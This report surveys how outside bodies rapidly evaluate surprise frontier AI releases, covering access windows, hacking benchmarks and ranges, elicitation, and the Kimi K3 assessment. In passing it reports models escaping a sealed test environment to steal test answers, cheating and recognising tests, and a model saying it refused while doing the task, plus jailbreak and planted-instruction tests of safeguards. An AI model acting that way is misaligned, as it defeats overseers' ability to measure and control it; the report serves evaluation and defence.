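# Rapid independent evaluation of a surprise frontier AI model release

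## What is a surprise frontier release, and what must a rapid evaluation find out?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A release is a surprise when a developer makes such a model available, or is about to, before anyone outside the company has had time to plan and run tests on it. In a rapid independent evaluation, a public or private body outside the developer tests the model within days and controls its own findings, so that governments, network defenders and the public don't have to rely only on the developer's account.

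Few organisations do this work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI or AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside NIST, the American standards agency. Among the private evaluators, METR measures how well models work on their own, including at AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and other misaligned behaviour, SecureBio covers biology and biosecurity, and Irregular specialises in cyberattack. Some of them now have inside access to developers. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the access fell short of what the company had promised.

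### How a model can arrive

A release is a surprise when evaluators have little time to test the model, whether or not the company kept it secret. A company could advertise a model for months and still give testers only a weekend. The important questions are who can access the model before the public does and whether anyone can withdraw it afterwards.

The mildest case is a closed-weight model that evaluators see at a few days' notice. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay on the developer's computers, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. The developer can give chosen evaluators early access, but this access window can be very short. UK AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch in February 2026, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with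 AI help, mostly from developers' own safety documents. Apollo also had early access to that model but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a version saved during training that may differ from the one released to the public.

Nobody can test a closed model before launch without an invitation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a system that depends on companies volunteering access, and one interviewee concluded that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the American approval windows for new models were also still voluntary in July 2026. But the developer can largely reverse a closed release. It can watch how people use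 the model, tighten filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model. This helps most with harm that builds up gradually. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that reversibility does much less against sudden, severe harm that comes without warning.

Sometimes a developer launches a closed model with no published safety testing. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI did this with Grok 4 in July 2025, although the company had signed commitments in Seoul the year before to be open about its risk assessments. GPT-5.4 Pro is a more arguable case. OpenAI launched it in March 2026 with a safety document that covered only the ordinary version, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) criticized the release in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, then added a correction after readers pointed out that "Pro" is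 probably the same model with extra machinery that runs it many times and picks the best answer. The correction weakens the criticism but doesn't fully answer it, because OpenAI had acknowledged, for GPT-5, that this kind of extra computing can raise scores on some evaluations.

After such a launch, any paying customer can start testing the same day. But customers must test the model with its safeguards on (the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to prevent misuse) and pay full price. Mahajan and the co-author first noticed how expensive this could be when they mistakenly ran one biology benchmark on the previous Pro version, which cost them $6,000. As with any closed release, the developer can still change or withdraw the model, but the public will have been using it in the meantime.

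An open-weight release is different because anyone with the hardware can download the parameters, run the model and modify it. Evaluators can test it without asking permission, and so can attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, bans and withdrawal all depend on control over access, which the developer permanently loses by publishing the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests survives the download, but people who hold the weights can often undo it easily. The developer can therefore restrict the model in response to an evaluation only before the weights are published. Some developers leave time for this between launching a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by the 27th, so evaluators had eleven days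 in which a finding could, in principle, have affected the release of the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published them.

Theft or a leak is the worst case for an evaluator, and the one least has been written about. The Frontier Model Forum notes that someone could compromise a model's weights during training, and that some capabilities would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated adversary had them. A rapid evaluation could then have to begin before the developer has finished its own tests, and perhaps before it has added any safeguards. Nobody could be confident of recovering every stolen copy, and outsiders could test the model only if the leak were public or if the developer admitted the loss and let them use its own copy.

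### What the result is for

An evaluation that finishes in a week is useful only if it can change what somebody does. A government has roughly four options. It can warn defenders, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did in December 2026. The Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest hacking test in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It can ask the developer to restrict the model to vetted users or hold back the weights. It can press for stronger safeguards. Or it can do nothing, which is a respectable choice and probably ought to be a common one. For example, CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, gave no cause for alarm. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model to date, but only modestly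 better than DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had already examined, and still behind the leading American models.

Those choices depend on the answers to three questions. Is the model more capable than what people can already get, in a domain where capability is dangerous? Do its safeguards hold? How sure are we of those two answers?

How a new model's capabilities compare with those already available matters more than their absolute level. If an attacker could get the same help last month from another model, the new one changes little. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattack, autonomous AI research, and sometimes deception. It also matters whether an ability is already available without monitoring. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven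 months on its hacking tests. An open-weight model can therefore fall well short of the frontier and still be the first to offer an ability unmonitored.

Safeguards determine who can use whatever ability the evaluators find. If they hold, managing a dangerous capability is mainly the developer's job. If they fail, or if anyone can remove them, defenders have to assume that attackers have the capability. Confidence in the findings limits how drastic a response can be, because telling every hospital and bank to change its plans takes better evidence than asking a developer to recheck a filter. The joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) published a week after the model's launch, briefly covered capability, safeguards and confidence. It found that the model was better at hacking than the best earlier open-weight model but well below the leading American models, and that its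 safeguards did not stop the attacks. Its estimate of overall capability had a wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### The kinds of test

The quickest test is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers and mostly automatic marking. It is good for ranking a new model against old ones. Its scores are only loosely related to real harm, since making a virus takes more than knowing virology, and a model that was trained on the questions will score above its ability.

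Agentic tasks come closer to real work. The evaluator gives the model a goal and some tools, typically a command line, and lets it act over many steps. The standard agentic task in hacking is capture-the-flag, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string. AISI grades its tasks by difficulty, from those a technically minded novice could manage to those that take an expert with ten or more years' experience. No model could finish an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

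Each of those tasks tests one skill, but a real intrusion combines dozens of steps, so evaluators also use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The evaluators give the model a foothold in the network, let it work until it finishes or reaches its limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and count the steps it completed. They usually repeat this ten times. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt.

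It is easy to read too much into that, because The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders deliberately included a workable route. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that hacking evaluations should include defenders who fight back. AISI has since built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards switched off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Last Ones is now too easy to separate the strongest models, but it is still useful for assessing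 a new model that may be some months behind them.

Evaluators disagree about whether single-skill tests overestimate or underestimate the risk a model poses. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* observes that models often do well on separate tasks but then fail to chain them or to recover from their own errors, and concludes that single-skill tests underestimate operational risk. Yet that failure seems to suggest that the tests overestimate it. Either way, evaluators have reason to run both single-skill tests and tests that require a model to chain tasks.

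An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers split volunteers, often novices, into a group with the model and a group with ordinary resources such as internet search, give both the same task, and compare the results. This is close to what a government wants to know about biological weapons, since the worry is that a model could help someone make them. But uplift studies are slow and expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that they are feasible for every new model.

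Other tests examine the model's own conduct: whether it cheats, deceives its users, evades oversight or deliberately does badly. These tests have become hard to leave out. According to Chatham House, in July 2026 OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In the same week, AISI published research in which every model it tested cheated at times to reach its objective. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, complicates all such work because it may lead the model to behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why examining the final checkpoint shortly before release is not enough.

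### Why a score is a lower bound

A model may fail a task because it can't do it, or because it refused, had a poor prompt or a broken tool, or ran out of compute. Elicitation means ruling out those other explanations through better prompts, better tools, more compute or further training. If the model succeeds without cheating or having seen the answer, it can do the task. Evaluators therefore treat a score as a lower bound on the model's ability, since a failure shows only that the model did not do the task on that attempt, under those conditions.

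How far a measured score can fall below a model's true ability depends on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, ran each task several times independently, and added earlier results from hacking tests. Raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions. A tenfold increase added about as much on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, although the study used only 12 of its problems. The extra budget added a third of a point on a medical benchmark and a software one.

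To see whether a test had reached its ceiling, they looked at how steeply the score was still climbing when the budget ran out. If y(T) is the average score after T tokens, the slope at the end is

g = [y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that went from 40% to 43% over the last doubling would have a slope of about 10. They counted anything under 1 as flat. On the capture-the-flag tasks all ten models were still climbing at the limit, and so were three of the five on The Last Ones. Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, where they unlocked harder tasks. This is bad news for a hurried test of a surprise model, since a small fixed budget can hide the very improvement that the evaluators are looking for.

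The study arguably tested the model under generous conditions. On most of the benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any one of up to 999 submitted answers was right, and in half the runs the model received feedback after each try on whether it had succeeded. Few people who use a model to answer medical questions have someone to check each answer, but a hacker can tell whether an attempted break-in worked.

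Evaluators need to handle refusals separately. Developers sometimes keep a version of a model with reduced safety training, only for testing, and CAISI and AISI tested the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison with their safeguards disabled. With open-weight models, evaluators can often just try again. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. However, AISI did no special elicitation on the open models and says it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

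The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to match the effort a realistic adversary would invest, and to leave some margin because users keep finding better techniques in the months after a release. A score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to complete.

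## How quickly have independent evaluators worked so far?

How fast an evaluator can work depends first on when it gets the model. For closed models, the useful measure is how long the evaluator has access before launch. For open-weight models, it is the number of days from release until an evaluator publishes a result. The public record of both is patchy, but it shows that evaluators can settle some questions in a week and leave others unexamined.

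### Access windows before launch

Most of what outsiders know about access windows comes from evaluators' own reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Most of the table below draws on miclchen's collection of the relevant passages. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio gives the same dates in its report.

| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time with the model | Origin of the figure |
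|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week | METR report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | system card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | system card and METR report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | METR report |
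| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week | system card and later paper |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | METR report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, from 2 to 9 April | SecureBio report |
| Releases around July 2026, unnamed | several testers | in some cases days, where they once had weeks | interviews with Axios |

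These rows aren't a fair sample, because miclchen could list only models for which somebody had disclosed a duration. Many others had outside testing of unknown length, so an average of these figures would mean very little. A window can also be longer than the time anyone spends testing. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the model launched on 7 August. That four-week window is the only one in the table that could reach the 20 working days the EU's code of practice recommends as a minimum for most such tests.

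The table is only weak evidence that windows have been shrinking steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, then two or three weeks with several OpenAI models in 2025. Anthropic has given the shortest windows since then, to a government institute. It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the year, the developer or the kind of test.

The better evidence that testing time is shrinking comes from testers themselves, some of whom told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before. They named no models, and evaluators naturally want more time, so their account is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. They also said that several testers often have to share one connection to the model, with a usage cap that they hit before they can run a large evaluation. The number of days doesn't reflect this limit, so seven days under a tight cap may be less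 useful than three without one.

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows roughly what a prepared team can do in about a week. SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. It ran four question benchmarks on the later checkpoint, as well as a test of which requests the model refuses and two sets of agentic tasks, including designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the models by hand.

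In eight days, SecureBio was able to measure the model's knowledge of virology, but not to determine who could get access to that knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, the model scored 52%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded and better than every human expert who had taken the test. The agentic results were less clear. The model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest, and in some runs it said it was refusing and then did much of the task anyway. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards, and it says it is uncertain whether they would hold.

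### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best example so far of a fast result on a model that outsiders badly wanted to understand. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Nobody else could check the company's account of it. Within about a week, AISI published the results already described, which were 73% on the expert hacking tasks and 3 completed attempts out of 10 on The Last Ones.

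AISI published its results a week after the announcement, but its testing may have taken longer. It needed access from Anthropic and could have started before then, though its post doesn't give the dates. The testing was also compute-intensive. AISI ran each expert task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and the ten attempts on The Last Ones could have used a billion tokens in total.

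AISI's preparation had begun in 2023, when it questioned models in a chat window. It moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and then built whole simulated networks. It had run the same tests on many earlier models, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2022 on the easier tasks. When Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, AISI could immediately compare this with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Without that comparison, the result would have been hard to interpret.

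Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Even a well-prepared test can produce scores that later change. Mythos Preview originally scored 73% on the hardest tasks, but its score appeared as 68.6% when AISI evaluated GPT-5.5, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. The set of tasks may have changed in between. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, so Mythos Preview was slightly ahead by the first figure and slightly behind by the second. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was ahead, with three completed attempts to GPT-5.5's two. No government should base a decision on gaps that small, but either score would have been enough to warn defenders that a model could now do most expert tasks.

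Two months before the Mythos Preview results, Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 without reaching a verdict. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, then launched the model on 5 February. The launch came 12 days after the first checkpoint, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. According to a passage miclchen quotes from Anthropic's system card, Apollo would have needed to develop new experiments and decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage".

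This contrast has more to do with what each evaluator was testing than with how many days it had. AISI was testing whether a model could break into a network, and it can still use a network it built last year for that, as long as the network is hard enough. Apollo's tests for deception, however, become less useful as models get better at recognising them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models were increasingly cheating in evaluations and learning when they were in one. If Apollo had run its existing experiments and published a clean result it didn't trust, it could have given people false reassurance. Declining was the better choice, though it left Anthropic's customers without Apollo's judgement on launch day.

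Hacking tests have a similar problem once they become too easy for models. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. An evaluator can't build such a test in the week after a surprise release.

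### GPT-5.4 Pro

Outsiders sometimes have no early results to read. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, and critics could find no safety evaluations for it. When they corrected their article, they also acknowledged that the practice went back further than they had thought, at least to o3-pro.

OpenAI had explained its reasoning for earlier models. For o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 system card because the two shared an underlying model. For GPT-5, it treated the ordinary version's results as a strong proxy for the Pro setting and didn't repeat most of the tests. It measured the Pro setting separately for biology, where the model was close to the company's threshold for high risk. The critics found nothing to show whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

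Judging by SecureBio's figures for the previous generation, the proxy seems decent but imperfect. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% and ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%, excluding the questions each model refused. The margin of error on the Pro score is almost four points either way, so the real difference could be anywhere from three to eleven points.

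GPT-5.2 Pro launched in December 2025, also without a system card of its own. The critics' best guess was that it remained the strongest model for some sensitive biology tasks until Opus 4.6 appeared nearly two months later. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI runs filters on its service. They worried mainly that researchers would get a false picture of what current models can do. They proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation quickly assess such models after launch, and they expected cost to be the main obstacle.

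### Days from release to the first official result

Evaluations of open-weight models are easier to date. CAISI produced all five results in the next table, working jointly with UK AISI on the one for Kimi K3.

| Model | Release | First official result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
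| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, weights later | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026, weights about two weeks later | 17 September 2026 | 34 from the announcement, about 20 from the weights |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. Vals AI's *GLM 5.2* lists that model's release as 13 June, three days before CAISI's date for the weights, perhaps because Z.ai offered the model first on its own service. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, confirms that Z.ai released the weights after testing with vetted security partners.

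Testing took less time than the publication dates suggest. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 but published in mid-December, and its page includes a count of downloads one month after release, which it couldn't have had before 6 December. It also measured how often the model followed Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages, including about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. That finding is interesting but not urgent. On Cybench, a standard set of hacking tasks, the model scored 40%, the same as the older DeepSeek V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5%. Defenders could have learned most of what they needed to know from the Cybench result alone, and CAISI could have published it weeks earlier.

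The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro went much faster, and the model was hardly a surprise. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) calls it "long-awaited". Its 865 gigabytes of weights were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on launch day, as *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) noted. CAISI ran the model on cloud processors and tested it on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

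CAISI (2026) committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but on CAISI's list it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A government relying on DeepSeek's figures would have thought the model six months more advanced than CAISI found it to be.

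CAISI also saved testing time with item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI already had results for many models on 16 benchmarks, which gave it a good idea of how hard the tasks were. It could therefore run a new model on some of the tasks and estimate how it would do on the rest. It did this for its main hacking benchmark, running V4 Pro on only a subset of the 285 challenges and publishing an estimated score of 32% for the full set. On CAISI's combined scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so the odds for Opus were about three times as high.

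The shortcut assumes that tasks that are hard for most models are also hard for the new one. That is usually reasonable, but a model with unusual training could break the pattern, and evaluators of a surprise release have to worry about such models. A quick estimate can also stay in use after the need for speed has passed. When CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results in July, the comparison table still listed V4 Pro's hacking score as 32%, with the same note that it was an estimate. CAISI's page on V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, not whether the model's safeguards work.

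CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which took 22 days from the release of the weights, did cover safeguards, and its results show why the extra work was worthwhile. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), and it refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), without any malicious framing, and it refused none. An evaluator with time only for the first test could easily have concluded that the safeguards were fairly good.

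CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 through instructions planted in emails, calendar entries and documents. It used 31 public attacks, none of which worked, and an automated system that searched for new ones. CAISI also had to take care with smaller details of set-up. For example, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends.

CAISI (2026) finished its evaluation of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later. The day before publication, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which turned out to be better at hacking than GLM-5.2, although its weights were not yet public. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release was still correct, but defenders now had a newer model to worry about.

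The timing of CAISI's GLM-5.3 result is harder to explain. CAISI had just evaluated the model's predecessor and this time tested only hacking, yet it published the result almost three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and on 29 September published their own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

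Other evaluators took even longer. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, more than any other openly available model the company had tested. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results the next day, 77 days after the announcement. It found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These findings can help people plan for the next model, but attackers had already had the weights for about two months when they were published.

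### Why some results came faster

The fast evaluators reused tests that already had scores from older models. AISI did this with Mythos Preview and CAISI with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and SecureBio's clearest findings on GPT-5.5 also came from benchmarks it had built and tried on human experts beforehand. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments, and a few more days would probably not have been enough. A ready test set isn't sufficient, though, as the three weeks for GLM-5.3 show. Evaluators also need a working copy of the model, enough computing power to run it, and a decision to put the model ahead of their other work.

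The slower results often covered more. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment found a weakness in the safeguards that a test of refusals alone would have missed. AISI's comparison of open and closed models, which included DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out more than two months after that model's release. It found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A government deciding what to do about one model this week doesn't need to wait for an analysis of this trend.

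Testing did not cause all of the delay. CAISI held finished work on GLM-5.2 for nine days and published Kimi K2 Thinking's hacking scores together with its download figures. With Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI published a small set of results after seven days, called them preliminary, and updated the page three weeks later. For slower assessments, an agency could also release the hacking results as soon as it has checked them and add the rest later.

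## What happened when Kimi K3 was released in July 2026?

Kimi K3 is the best-documented surprise release so far. UK AISI and CAISI assessed the model before its weights were public. They tested only a small part of its hacking ability, but later tests have supported their ranking.

### The first week

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, just before a major AI conference in Shanghai. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Customers could use K3 in the company's apps or connect their own software to it. Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 27 July and said it was working with hosting companies to prepare for them. It conceded that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but ranked it above the other models it had tested.

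Outsiders had little other information that day. Despite its headline, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that K3 had been available for only hours, that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate its reliability, and that developers could not yet run the model themselves.

Independent results on general ability arrived the next day. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly on its test of factual knowledge, up from 33% for Moonshot's earlier K2.6. K3's hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. A government could not tell from these results whether the model would help someone break into a hospital's network.

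By 20 July, AISI had published its comparison of open and closed models, which Clark (2026) discussed that day in *Import AI 465*. AISI said in the comparison that it intended to test K3 on the same basis once the weights were public. But CAISI posted its joint assessment with AISI at 8 a.m. Washington time on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

### The tests and their results

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks concerns a real flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The flaws all date from 2024 or later and have fixes, so the benchmark measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, not whether it can discover a new one. Such attacks are still useful to criminals because many people are slow to install updates.

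The model gets a lot of help. According to the benchmark's paper, *ExploitBench* (2026), it receives V8's source code from before the repair and ready-made copies of the vulnerable and repaired programs. It may alter V8 while experimenting, but the finished attack has to work on an unaltered copy.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that each task is scored on 16 milestones. The model has to make V8 run the faulty code, then crash it, then gain abilities such as reading and writing the program's memory at will. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in which the model takes control of the program and runs code of its own choosing. V8's normal defences stay on throughout. Software checks every milestone automatically, which greatly helps an evaluator who has only a week.

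On the public leaderboard, a model's score is the average share of milestones it reaches. If the institutes scored K3 the same way, its 32% means it reached about 5 of the 16 milestones per flaw on average, compared with about 4 for GLM-5.2 and 12 for the leading American models. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the flaws.

The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with the usual ten attempts and 100-million-token limit. The table below combines the results in CAISI's text with figures from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

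| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 attempts | 1 | not stated | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The institutes did not name the American models behind these averages, but AISI's earlier results give a rough idea of where K3 stood. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, the best closed model five months earlier.

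K3's one complete attack in ten attempts is harder to interpret. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed an attack. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, as AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview. One success in ten might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but on a real network the nine failures could set off alarms.

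K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. The institutes had disabled the American models' safeguards, so the table compares the version of K3 that any customer could use with versions of those models that the public could not get. For someone choosing a tool for an attack in July 2026, the practical difference was probably smaller than 76% against 32%, but the institutes did not measure how much smaller.

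This finding mattered more because Moonshot was going to release K3's weights. If K3 helped with attacks while Moonshot was hosting it, there was little reason to expect it to refuse more often once downloaded. The finding was narrow, however, because the K3 assessment reported no separate tests with openly malicious requests or jailbreaks, which CAISI had used on GLM-5.2.

### Why the institutes ran so few tests

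The institutes described their results as preliminary and said they came from a small set of public and private benchmarks. CAISI had tested Moonshot's K2 Thinking on software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking, but for K3 it reported only hacking results. Moonshot said in its launch post that an early version of K3 had done most of its team's work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Kernel optimization is part of AI research, so outsiders might have wanted to see that ability tested too.

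Even the overall hacking score was based only on the 41 ExploitBench tasks and did not include The Last Ones. If K3 was worse at attacking browsers than at, say, attacking websites or breaking weak encryption, the estimate would be too low, and more attempts at the same 41 tasks would not reveal the problem.

The institutes said only that they had to be selective "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", without saying what those specifics were. The most likely explanation is that they could reach K3 only through Moonshot's own service and did not want to show Moonshot their private tests. This is an inference, and neither institute has said it about K3.

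An evaluator that runs a model on its own computers can keep the whole test private. If it uses the developer's service instead, it sends the developer every instruction and everything the model reads as it works, including files, error messages and replies from the simulated network. The developer can store all of this, which would give it the hacking tasks and, when an attempt succeeds, something close to an answer key.

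The developer might train its next model on some of this material, either deliberately or by using customer traffic without noticing whose it was. That model could then score well without having become any better at hacking, which would mainly damage later evaluations. The current evaluation is also at risk, because a developer that recognises an evaluator's account could give it a different version of the model or stricter filters.

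AISI's usual practice and its choice of tests both support this reading. AISI did not use the developers' services for the open-weight models in its July comparison, and it planned to test K3 the same way only after the weights came out. ExploitBench was already public, so running it revealed nothing new. The Last Ones was private, but AISI had already used it on several closed models, which run on their developers' computers. It was also becoming too easy for the best models, so AISI had less to lose by exposing it again.

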